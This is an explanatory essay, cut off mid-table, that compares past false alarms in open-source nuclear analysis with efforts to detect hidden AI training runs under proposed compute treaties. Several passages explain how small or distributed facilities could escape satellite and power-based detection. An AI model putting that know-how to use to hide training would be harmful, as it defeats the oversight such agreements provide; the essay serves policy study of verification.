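# False alarms and retracted claims in open-source nuclear analysis, and what they mean for monitoring AI

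## How outsiders look for hidden nuclear sites and hidden AI training runs

Open-source analysis uses only material anyone may obtain, such as commercial satellite images, public records and published sensor data. Independent analysts have used it since the early 2000s to search for secret nuclear sites, and some researchers who design agreements on artificial intelligence now propose it as one way to search for secret AI projects. At a suspected nuclear site, an inspector can also wipe a cotton cloth over a wall or a pipe, and a laboratory can find uranium particles on it whose composition points to the process that made them. Training a forbidden AI model leaves no comparable residue, and from the road or in satellite images, a data centre doing so looks the same as one running models to answer customers' questions.

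### What a secret nuclear programme has to build

A country that wants a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either requires an industrial plant. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons designers want around 90 per cent. An enrichment plant raises the share, now usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons, and a second plant then has to dissolve the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium.

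Analysts look for signatures, which are features that can be seen or measured from outside and point to a particular activity. Reactors have strong signatures, mainly because they must get rid of heat. A reactor's thermal power, the heat it produces in megawatts (MWt), also determines how much plutonium it can make. In *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, Krawec (2025) uses the example of China's CFR-600, a type of reactor that produces more plutonium than it consumes. An analyst should expect a windowless concrete building 40 to 50 metres long, probably with a domed roof, beside a ventilation stack and inside a security fence, with channels that bring in seawater and return it. Krawec identified the dome from its curved shadow and saw the discharged water flowing back into the sea. An image from September 2022 showed the outline of the second unit's reactor vessel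 while the building around it was still open.

A centrifuge plant gives an analyst much less evidence. It draws modest power, sheds little heat and fits into a plain hall or a tunnel, so the case for one tends to rest on fences, earthworks, purchasing records and informants. Sampling matters most at sites like these. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, improvised the method in the 1990s. By the IAEA's account, inspectors could not take conventional samples at a bombed Iraqi facility, so they wiped the debris with cotton towels. They found uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched.

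The IAEA says it adopted environmental sampling as an inspection measure in 1996. According to the agency, dust from a swipe can show whether separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium is present and how old the material is. Sampling covers past as well as present work, according to *Environmental sample analysis*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The mix of isotopes in the particles can be characteristic of the process inside the plant (Lützenkirchen 2010, *How To Find the Needle in a Hay Stack*). This evidence still needs some care, because second-hand equipment can carry in particles from another country.

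### Who looks, and what they can see

Four groups do much of the independent nuclear analysis. The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington (hereafter the Institute) specialises in enrichment and in estimating how much bomb material a country could make. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, is best known for counting warheads. Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California specialise in working out where photographs and videos were taken. 38 North, a website of the Stimson Center in Washington, monitors North Korea.

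All of them depend on image resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 metres and return to the same spot every five days. At that resolution, a reactor building 45 metres long spans four or five pixels. An analyst can still notice that somebody has cleared a hillside or started a large structure, and Krawec recommends treating such images as a reason to buy a sharper picture of the same place. At 1 metre, the building is 45 pixels long and its outline is clear. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that most commercial providers offered little better than this sixteen years ago, when an analyst could spot an aircraft on a runway but could not tell what type it was. At 30 centimetres, the same building spans 150 pixels, and a careful analyst can tell a car from a lorry and count the larger units of roof equipment.

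Several companies now offer slightly sharper images, at 25 centimetres, and others photograph the whole globe every day at 50 centimetres. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and an analyst can compare two passes for signs that heavy vehicles disturbed a road in between. No commercial image, at any resolution, shows what is happening under a roof.

The analysts have had real successes. In 2010 Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris of the Federation were about to publish an estimate of 5,100 American warheads when the US government released the true figure, 5,113. In 2021 Kristensen traced a Chinese television clip to a missile training area where inflatable domes covered new silos. Other researchers, including Korda, then used the domes to find three fields with room for 320 silos, and US Strategic Command soon confirmed the finds. These cases make the method look slightly better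 than it is, because the warhead count rested on decades of budget papers and treaty data, and the silo fields had a repeated, distinctive signature in open desert. Korda warns that most analysts outside government teach themselves, and that without training and quality control they risk spreading reckless or incorrect work.

None of these independent groups can enter a building, compel an answer or compare what is inside with the government's declaration of its nuclear material. The IAEA receives those declarations, and its inspectors go inside to measure the material and take swabs. Where a state has accepted an Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access, they can also look for undeclared activity. But inspectors can go only where a state has agreed to let them.

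### What a hidden training run would be

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Chips repeatedly process an enormous amount of data and adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer. A hidden training run is one that somebody conceals from people entitled to know about it.

Whether anyone is entitled to know depends on the rules, and most proposals set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations in a run (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, defend this approach on the grounds that the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for the danger of the model, and researchers cannot yet judge a model's safety directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial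 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also argues that inspectors can check a computing limit because frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds from four proposals: that draft and three others from 2025, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes 10,000 H100-equivalents, each achieving 40 per cent of a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

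| Proposal | Bans runs above | Requires approval or monitoring above | Time for 10,000 H100-equivalents to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | 4 weeks |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |

The proposals' thresholds for an offence therefore differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues chose the low end of that range because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to become dangerous, and because better algorithms keep making the models produced by a run of a given size more capable. Their ban would prohibit a repeat of the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

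No international agreement sets such a limit today, so a claim that a hidden training run breached one could arise only under a future treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. The United States and China have agreed only to much narrower measures. In September 2026 they settled on a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it requires notification and risk assessment for training runs that cross it and does not forbid them.

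In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms a hidden training run could take, using a framework they adapted from the IAEA's. The run could take place in a secret building full of chips, or in a known data centre whose operator declares one job and runs another. An operator might also split a run among several smaller sites, each secret or known.

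Larger secret data centres are easier to find. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centres above that level, chiefly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. They add that this threshold comes from a single open study and assumes no concealment, and they would not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chip sales set a loose upper limit on how much computing power could be hidden. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unexplained. Small sites are more troubling, because on the table's assumptions a 1 MW site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the strictest proposed ban in about four weeks, and satellites may miss a site that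 small. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

An analyst who has located a data centre still has to work out whether it is being used to train AI, and instruments can help. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter on a data centre's supply and detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, when the operator made no attempt to hide them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97 per cent accuracy in telling training from inference and other computing, using a probe on the power supply of one real chip. But someone has to be allowed in to fit the meter or probe, and an analyst working from satellite images and company filings does not have that access.

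For this reason, specialists give open-source work a minor role. Baker and colleagues list it among the less robust supplements to their six main methods, and Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Even so, the first public alarms may well come from open sources, because outsiders don't need permission to look.

### Ways of being wrong

Claims about hidden nuclear sites and hidden AI training runs can be wrong about what a site is, how large it is, whether the evidence is genuine and relevant, or what the site is being used for. Suppose an analyst announces that a windowless hall outside a provincial town holds 50,000 AI chips, cites leaked purchase orders as proof, and says the chips were used in the spring to train a banned model. The hall may be a cold store, or a data centre with only 5,000 chips. The purchase orders may be forged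 or may concern another site. Even if the building, chip count and documents are as claimed, the chips may have been used that spring to run models for customers. Similarly, a suspected nuclear reactor may have a tenth of the alleged thermal power, or may be real but idle.

A false alarm is a claim, later shown to be wrong, that a prohibited or secret activity exists. An exaggerated estimate of a real bomb programme is a serious error but not a false alarm, because the programme exists. The distinction is less clear for computing thresholds, where the size of a training run determines whether it is a violation, so a tenfold overestimate can make a lawful run look like a violation.

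The opposite error is a miss, in which observers overlook or explain away real activity. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared facilities at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while secret weapons work went on in other buildings at the same site. Misses can also come from reading too much into an absence. Krawec warns that the lack of a steam plume at the CFR-600 does not mean the reactor is off, because a sodium-cooled design may never produce a visible one. With the same evidence, an analyst who demands stronger proof before speaking will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real activity.

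In a retraction, the author publicly withdraws a claim. In a revision, the author changes a figure but keeps the claim, and in a rebuttal, someone else refutes it. Many wrong claims end in a rebuttal that the author never accepts, so a count of retractions understates the number of errors.

Krawec teaches image analysis in four stages: learn the context, obtain the images, study them, and assess the findings. To judge an accusation, the analyst also has to decide what the building is for and how large it is, then find out where the claim came from and what the site is doing. The analyst should test the innocent explanation as rigorously as the guilty one. The next step is to estimate the odds that the claim is true, using the base rate (the share of all candidate sites that really are what the observer is looking for) and the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence (how many times more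 probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false). Finally, the analyst publishes the findings, has a duty to correct mistakes and, where an agreement allows it, requests a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspect site at short notice.

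## Deciding what a building is for

Analysts usually work out what a building is for by comparing it with buildings whose purpose is known. The method fails when very different industries put up similar buildings. From 2009, IAEA experts thought a factory complex in north-eastern Syria looked like a planned uranium enrichment plant. The suspicion lasted until November 2011, when a journalist telephoned the engineer who had built it as a textile mill.

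### The spinning factory at Al-Hasakah

In 2006 a Kuwaiti newspaper raised the first alarm when it reported, citing Western European intelligence agencies, that relatives of Syrian President Bashar al-Assad had been doing secret nuclear work at Al-Hasakah since 2004. Nobody confirmed the story, according to Mark Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The IAEA was looking for an unknown customer of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Its investigators searched satellite images of the Middle East and, after the Kuwaiti report, settled on the largest industrial complex in Al-Hasakah. The agency already had building plans for a plant where Libya had planned to install Khan's centrifuges, and the Syrian complex seemed to match them.

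The Associated Press published the allegation on 1 November 2011, in a story that Arab News carried, citing a senior diplomat and a former UN investigator, both anonymous. The investigator said the layout matched the Libyan plans almost exactly, with one large building, three smaller workshops and a similar covered car park. He had seen no evidence that anyone ever installed centrifuges there, and the complex now appeared to be a cotton-spinning plant. The allegation was therefore about why Syria had originally built the complex, and nobody could test that by looking at what was inside in 2011.

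There were good reasons for suspicion. Israel had bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor in 2007, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor. Inspectors who visited Syria in August 2026 established that the Assad government had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The former UN investigator had seen letters from a Syrian deputy minister, written after Pakistan's nuclear test of 1998, proposing cooperation with Khan. Syria had not answered the IAEA's request to visit Al-Hasakah.

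Jeffrey Lewis began testing the idea on his blog a week before the story appeared, because reporters were already asking about the site. In the first post, Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011), he matched ground photographs to the satellite image and identified the complex as a spinning mill whose website was full of pictures of textile machines. The website could still have been a cover story, since the Internet Archive first copied it in November 2007, two months after the Israeli raid. The buildings were older. They appeared in an image from 2004 and probably in one from 2001, so Syria might have built them for centrifuges and converted them in a hurry.

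Three days later, in Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011), Lewis added two Arabic articles that a student, Anna Erokhina, had found. According to the articles, the company dates from 1976, imported its East German machines in 1983 and was modernised between 2001 and 2008. Lewis still wanted to know whether the buildings were as old as the company's history implied, and whether they had any feature that suggested another purpose.

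Much of what people had noticed about the site fitted both a textile mill and a centrifuge plant. Syria could have put textile machines into an abandoned centrifuge hall. A truck with a mounted machine gun followed two film-makers throughout their visit to the town in 2009, but a police state may follow foreigners for many reasons. One reader pointed out that no high-voltage lines ran to the complex, which fitted neither use, since a spinning mill needs them as much as a centrifuge plant does. Their absence still briefly looked like evidence of guilt, because Lewis wondered whether Syria had buried them, which he thought would be an excellent sign of concealment. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2011) published a three-dimensional model of the site by its research assistant Tamara Patton. Anyone could rotate it in Google Earth, which made the layout easier to study, but either a mill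 or a centrifuge plant could have had that layout.

Another reader challenged Paul-Anton Krüger, a reporter for the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, to ask the German suppliers. Krüger describes his search in *Closing The File On Hasaka* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). He took manufacturers' names from the logos in the website's photographs and made calls until he reached a representative whose company had installed machines at the mill in 2003. The representative remembered the mill discarding older equipment from Textima, an East German state firm. Krüger then called a successor company in Chemnitz, and its chief executive, Jürgen Grobe, said, "I built that thing!"

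Grobe was the chief engineer from the spring of 1981 until the Syrians took over the plant in April 1984. He recalled more than 75,000 spindles, in a mill twice as big as the largest in Germany. Before Krüger sent him the satellite image, he described the layout, with three storage buildings beside the main hall. One was for the finished product, one for raw cotton and a smaller one for polyester, because the mill spun a blend of two-thirds cotton and one-third polyester. These are probably the three buildings that the former UN investigator had taken for workshops. If so, Grobe's account gives an ordinary explanation for the feature that had aroused suspicion.

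The dates decided between the two explanations, because the design is too old to be Khan's. Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer, Libya, was in January 1984, almost three years after Grobe started work. Lewis also obtained a Landsat satellite image from May 1984, and Patton overlaid it on a modern one. The main complex appears as a faint box in the right place. The image alone would leave Syria four months to buy Khan's design and put up the buildings, which is hardly enough for a complex of that size. Grobe's account and the machine imports of 1983 rule out even that. The Associated Press's follow-up story, *Engineer*, gives 1981 as the year of completion and reports that an East German state company drew the blueprints to Syrian plans from the mid-1970s, which would also rule out Khan's design.

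Nobody has fully explained why the complex resembled the Libyan plans. In Arms Control Wonk's *AP On Hasaka* (2011), Lewis wrote that outsiders needed to see the plans before they could judge what "almost exactly" meant. The plans were reportedly detailed enough to show where to install the toilet-paper holders. Lewis later suggested that somebody might have designed the Libyan plant to look like a textile factory. It is also easy to believe that the resemblance was a coincidence, because the investigators had searched a whole region for suspicious sites, and factories are commonly laid out as a big hall with a few smaller buildings beside it.

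Al-Hasakah was a false alarm, but nobody retracted it. Hibbs noted that the IAEA had never named the complex in its reports to its board, so it had no public accusation to withdraw. The Associated Press reported Grobe's account about a week after its first story, and a diplomat told the AP that investigators still wanted to visit because of the resemblance. Hibbs expected a visit to settle little, since Syria would have had time to remove any traces. The Washington Institute, a think tank, had proposed measuring the thickness of the concrete floor, which might show whether Syria had intended it for centrifuges. The institute also wanted the United States to use the revelations to press Syria for full inspections and Pakistan for access to Khan.

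Lewis thought the Associated Press had done everyone a service, because three well-placed people had told him that officials had already heard the rumour. He recalled that in 2005 American officials had passed around a story that North Korea had built a reviewing stand for a nuclear test. The stand did not exist, but the story escaped scrutiny because it never entered a formal briefing.

### The vessels in Myanmar

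In Myanmar (Burma), the dispute was over equipment, and no engineer came forward to say what the customer had really wanted it for. The Democratic Voice of Burma, a news organisation run by exiles, raised the alarm in June 2010. It supplied a film to Al Jazeera and published a supporting report, *Nuclear Related Activities in Burma* (2010), by Robert Kelley, a former IAEA director, and Ali Fowle. Their main source was Sai Thein Win, a former army major and missile engineer who had smuggled colour photographs of equipment out of military workshops.

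Earlier claims about Myanmar had gone wrong. According to Hibbs, a few websites published overhead pictures of a remote building in 2009 and speculated that it was a reactor, although the IAEA had already established that it was a machine shop. In January 2010 Kelley, Stricker and Brannan (2010) wrote for the Institute that the methods people had used publicly to identify secret nuclear sites in Myanmar were "flawed".

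The new report relied heavily on photographs of a "bomb reactor". In chemistry, a bomb is a sealed vessel strong enough to contain a violent reaction, and the name is unrelated to weapons. Reacting uranium tetrafluoride with magnesium or calcium in such a vessel can produce uranium metal. A secret memo showed that an army regiment at Thabeikkyin, which Kelley called the Nuclear Battalion, had ordered one for its "special substance production research department". Kelley and Fowle concluded that the technology was "only for nuclear weapons and not civilian use or nuclear power".

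In *Expert says Burma 'planning nuclear bomb'*, Kelley conceded that each item in the photographs could have other uses. He based his case on the combination of items and on who the customer was. He also described signs of deception. Myanmar had bought its European machine tools ostensibly for vocational training, but when a German diplomat and an expert visited the workshops, they found no university nearby and no women among the students. Some of the students wore military uniforms in photographs taken on other days.

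That is good evidence of a military workshop but much weaker evidence of a nuclear one, because people making missile parts would also have misled their suppliers, and Sai had made a pump part for a missile engine. He was not a nuclear specialist and could say little about what the other equipment was for beyond what people had told him. Kelley thought the workmanship was too poor for the programme to succeed, and told The Washington Times (2010), "We have seen no actual weapons components."

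The next year, the Institute's Albright and Walrond (2011) returned to the vessels in *Revisiting Bomb Reactors in Burma and an Alleged Burmese Nuclear Weapons Program*. They consulted an industry expert with decades of experience producing metals. He judged that the vessels could make uranium metal, but also rare-earth metals, titanium or vanadium, and that nobody could tell from the photographs and drawing which use was more likely. That gives the vessels a likelihood ratio close to one. Kelley and Fowle had called non-nuclear uses "relatively rare", yet this expert had spent years making other metals in the same kind of equipment. Myanmar also had large deposits of rare earths, and in December 2010 it agreed with South Korea to develop them.

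Even if the vessels were for uranium, that did not mean Myanmar was building a weapon. It openly wanted a research reactor from Russia, and Sai had seen a crude mechanism for driving a reactor control rod at the organisation that ordered the vessel. The 2010 report had hinted at highly enriched uranium, apparently because the vessel was small, but Albright and Walrond considered size a poor indicator. They did not clear Myanmar of suspicion, though. The vessels could also produce samarium-cobalt, whose magnets are used in missiles and gas centrifuges as well as civilian products.

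Other specialists shared their doubts. The Irrawaddy (2010) reported criticism from Olli Heinonen, a former colleague of Kelley's at the IAEA. In December 2011 the Institute described the allegations as "unsubstantiated and poorly evidenced", and US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the United States saw no signs of a substantial effort. The State Department's view changed more slowly. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control Report Sees Little Change* quotes the department's finding that its concerns were "partially allayed". A year later, according to the Association's *Compliance Report Cites Myanmar Gains*, the department had no information suggesting that the government of the day wanted nuclear weapons.

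Kelley and Fowle do not appear to have retracted their report. In a later article for the Democratic Voice of Burma, one of the accusing analysts wrote more cautiously that the machine tools were "possibly building" equipment that could produce uranium. Myanmar eventually signed an Additional Protocol, but Kelley warned that this was only the start of a potentially long process. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, the government might simply declare that it had no sites worth inspecting.

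The *Sydney Morning Herald*'s 2009 prediction that Myanmar would have a nuclear weapon within five years was "spectacularly wrong", as Selth writes in *Myanmar military nuclear ambitions*. He adds that any weapons scheme had barely reached the experimental stage. Critics rebutted the certainty with which Kelley and Fowle made their claim about the vessels, but the vessels' purpose remains unknown, so the claim is unproven rather than a demonstrated false alarm.

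### What a data centre looks like from above

Someone searching for a hidden AI site would start with the same kind of evidence the IAEA had at Al-Hasakah: a large hall and the smaller structures around it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what to look for in images with a resolution of at least 50 centimetres. The data hall, which houses the chips, is usually the largest building on the site. Its roof is flat or gently sloping, and often white or pale to reflect sunlight.

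Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is the most useful thing to find. Cooling towers release the heat into the air and stand in rectangular clusters, with round fans several feet across on top. Chillers, which draw heat out of the liquid circulating through the hall, look more like shipping containers. Air-cooled chillers have grids of small fans, which are generally clear only in images with a resolution finer than 30 centimetres. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so they don't appear in images.

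The power equipment is also distinctive. A substation, which changes the voltage of grid power, is typically an open grey lot with transformers and thin steel frames. Backup generators are narrow rectangles in regular rows along the hall and, unlike chillers, have no fans. Some sites generate their main power supply on site with gas turbines, which are larger and have round exhaust stacks. This equipment is not always visible. In a hot country such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors, the power station may be far away, and some Amazon data centres show no clear cooling equipment.

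To tell a data hall from a warehouse, the analyst looks at what surrounds the building. If there are only lorries and loading bays, it is probably a warehouse. Transformers, generators and cooling units suggest a data hall. The test works well for ruling out an ordinary distribution warehouse but less well for ruling out a cold store or a factory, which may have much of the same equipment. A substation next to a hall may also serve a neighbour.

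The Federation's analyst checked for these features at Colossus, the data centre in Memphis where xAI trains its models. The white-roofed hall might not have been recognisable by itself, but it was surrounded by three substations, rows of turbines and generators, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The local utility had published a satellite image with two of the substations marked. Like Grobe, the utility knew what the equipment was for because it had dealt with the customer.

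But the analyst already knew that Colossus was a data centre. An exercise of this kind can show which features data centres have, but not how many other buildings share them. The IAEA's experts likewise did not know how many other buildings would match when they compared a Syrian factory with the Libyan plans. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centres without knowing where to look, because the buildings may be too generic. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about sites above 10 MW, based on one image classifier's results. The two sources may disagree partly because recognising a data centre in a chosen image is easier than searching a whole country for one.

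An analyst can learn more about a building before the roof goes on. The developer Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a new data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation's analyst acknowledges, but the image gives a better idea of progress than the press release. Foundations can also show how many rows of server racks a hall is likely to contain.

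Old images would be less conclusive in an AI case than they were at Al-Hasakah. The allegation there was about the buildings' original purpose, so proof that Grobe had built a textile mill refuted it. But an operator can replace the servers in a bank's data hall with AI chips without changing the outside much, so even a complete construction history would not rule out that the site now houses AI chips.

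### Computing that has nothing to do with AI

The visible equipment at a data centre supplies electricity or removes heat, and none of it is specific to AI. A data centre that stores company records or streams films has the same kind of hall, substation and rows of generators. Kelley's argument from combination would fail here because any large data centre needs transformers, generators and chillers, so finding all three together is almost no evidence that the chips inside are for AI.

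Cryptocurrency mines are another likely source of false alarms. A mine is a building full of chips that repeat a calculation for a chance to earn digital coins. It uses a lot of power day and night, has to get rid of the heat, and has little need for a warehouse's loading bays. Koopmanschap and Barten list mines among the sites whose steady electricity demand resembles that of an AI facility. A lack of backup generators might be a weak sign of a mine, because a miner loses only income during a power cut and has less reason to pay for them. But a developer training a model can save its progress and resume after an interruption, so someone hiding a training run could do without generators too.

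Researchers disagree about how much satellite images can reveal. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images show little about the number or type of chips in a building, or about how much power it uses. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that no ordinary satellite image can show the chips, but argues that images can still help check visible construction and make broad estimates of capacity from the cooling equipment.

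To establish that a hall contains AI chips, an analyst would need to do what Krüger did and find the people who supplied or installed the equipment. The most useful witness would be whoever sold or delivered the chips, since a chiller manufacturer may not know which chips its product cools. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips partly because a chip is closer than a building to the activity that an agreement would regulate. They also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run across many data centres, which would make the purpose of any single building harder to judge.

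### How the signature fades

A smaller facility is harder to recognise because it needs only the cooling equipment that ordinary buildings have. Koopmanschap and Barten trace this change across facilities ranging from 10,000 H100-equivalents down to 100.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to remove about 10 MW of heat. It uses tall arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips and their supporting equipment fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, and a building that small rarely has a cooling tower. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

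As a rough estimate from these percentages, if every AI facility of this size had a cooling tower, finding one would have a likelihood ratio of about 33 at a small building (1 divided by 0.03) but only 2.3 at a very large one (1 divided by 0.43). The figure for small buildings may be too high, because the survey covers commercial buildings and omits factories, many of which have cooling towers. It could also be too low, because the 3 per cent includes small rooftop units that no analyst would mistake for a tall array on the ground.

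At 1,000 H100-equivalents the load is about 1 MW, and manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers with no cooling towers. Although only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings have central chillers, the signature fades because chillers of this size are the same units that cool hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices. A 10 MW cooling array, by contrast, looks out of proportion beside a small building.

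A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container, with outdoor condensers like those of any commercial air-conditioning system. About 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have packaged air-conditioning units of this kind, so seeing one raises the odds that a building is an AI facility by a factor of at most about 2.3 (the likelihood ratio). An analyst would have no reason to examine the site further. On the same assumptions about chip performance as before, a site this small would take nine or ten months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold of the strictest proposed ban. Ten such containers at ten different sites could reach it in about a month if the operator could link them efficiently.

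Electricity records also become less informative as power demand falls. A steady demand of 10 MW could come from a smelter, a paper mill, a chip factory or a cryptocurrency mine. At 1 MW it could come from a large hospital or a cold store, and at 100 kW from any of a great many mid-size businesses. An operator who generates power on site may leave no unusual utility record. Drones and aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in much finer detail than satellites can, but they capture only the outside and need permission to enter the airspace.

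The table lists the main features of an AI data centre alongside innocent sites that share them.

| Feature | Innocent sites that share it | What might separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Large hall with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses, factories, cold stores | Loading bays and lorries suggest a warehouse; construction images may show the layout for racks |
| Substation or switchyard | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, neighbouring businesses | Utility documents naming the customer |
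| Rows of backup generators | Non-AI data centres, hospitals, telephone exchanges | Little from outside; a mine has less need of them |
| Gas turbines with exhaust stacks | Power stations, large factories | Permits and planning records |
| Tall cooling towers on the ground | Non-AI data centres, factories, very large commercial buildings | The size of the towers compared with the building |
| Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices, non-AI data centres | Records or recollections of the supplier and installer |
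| Container with outdoor condensers | Shops, offices and other buildings with packaged air conditioning | Nothing visible from outside |
| Steady power demand day and night | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, cold stores | Chip purchases, or access to the building |
| Fences and guards | Military workshops, ordinary factories in a police state | Nothing visible from outside |

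## Estimating how large a facility is

Few people doubted that Pakistan's second reactor at Khushab, in Punjab province, was meant to make plutonium for weapons, as a nearby reactor had done since 1998, but they disagreed about its size. In July 2006 the Institute estimated its power at more than 1,000 MWt, about twenty times that of its neighbour. By 2015 the Institute had lowered its estimate to between 80 and 120 MWt. Most of the error in the 2006 estimate came from one object in a satellite image.

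### A ring five metres across

The Institute was the first to reveal the reactor publicly. Albright and Brannan (2006), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery Suggests Pakistan is Building a Second, Much Larger Plutonium Production Reactor*, used an image from June 2005, when part of the building still had no roof. The image showed a round metal object inside, about 5 metres across. They took it to be the reactor vessel, the tank that holds the fuel and the heavy water. Heavy water slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction.

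Assuming that Pakistan would fill a vessel of that size economically, Albright and Brannan calculated that the reactor could run at more than 1,000 MWt. In 220 days a year at full power, it would produce over 200 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, enough for 40 to 50 weapons at 4 to 5 kg each. The steps after the power estimate are sound, because such a reactor makes a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. Albright and Brannan cautioned that the power estimate was uncertain without confirmation from Pakistan, but the *Washington Post* ran the story on its front page with the figure of 40 to 50 bombs in the headline.

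Jeffrey Lewis admired Albright and Brannan's discovery but could not reproduce their power estimate. In Arms Control Wonk's *Pak Bomb Factory* (2006), he explains that reactors of one type produce roughly the same heat per cubic metre of core, so power grows with the cube of the vessel's width if its proportions stay the same. A vessel three times as wide as the old 50 MWt reactor's would have 27 times the volume and produce about 1,350 MWt. But the image showed only the new vessel's diameter, so its height was an assumption, and the old vessel was hidden under a dome. Lewis suspected that Albright and Brannan had had help from someone inside the government.

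Cubing the ring's width also magnifies small measurement errors. The image had a resolution of 0.7 metres, so the ring was about seven pixels wide, and an error of one pixel could raise the estimated volume by half.

American officials rejected the estimate within days. Cochran (2006), in *What is the Size of Khushab II?*, quotes a State Department spokesman who said the reactor would be "over 10 times less capable" than the Institute believed. The Washington Times (2006) reported that Pakistan's ambassador called the Institute's report "grossly exaggerated" but acknowledged that the reactor would add something to the country's arsenal. Neither government offered evidence, and both had reasons to play the reactor down. The Bush administration was asking Congress to approve a nuclear deal with India, and Lewis thought that news of a huge Pakistani weapons reactor could undermine the deal.

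The Institute replied on 4 August with *Further Discussion of the New, Large Khushab Reactor* (Albright and Brannan, 2006), which cited unnamed sources who had seen images of both vessels and judged the new one significantly larger. The paper also pointed to the American reactors at Savannah River, whose vessels were about 5 metres wide. Those reactors began in the 1950s at about 300 MWt, and within a decade their operators had raised them beyond 2,000 MWt. The comparison shows that a vessel of this width can support 1,000 MWt, but also that width alone leaves the power uncertain by a factor of about seven, even if the analyst has correctly identified the vessel.

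### What else the ring could be

Thomas Cochran, who directed the nuclear programme of the Natural Resources Defense Council (an American environmental group), had already suggested that the ring was a shield against heat and radiation, and that a much smaller vessel would go inside it. Albright and Brannan thought this unlikely. They argued that builders normally put up the vessel before the shield, and that the metal in a concrete shield would be wire and reinforcing bars. Earlier images had shown metal rings piled outside the building, and a crane had then lifted them in for workers to weld together.

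Cochran's paper of 8 September tested the idea against heavy-water reactors whose dimensions were public. NRX was a Canadian research reactor that started in 1947, and India had built CIRUS to a similar design. Dhruva was India's larger, newer plutonium producer.

| Reactor | Thermal power | Diameter of vessel | Diameter of what surrounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRX | 42 MWt | 2.7 m | 5.3 m, inside of the concrete shield |
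| CIRUS | 40 MWt | 2.8 m | 4.7 to 5.4 m, iron shielding rings |
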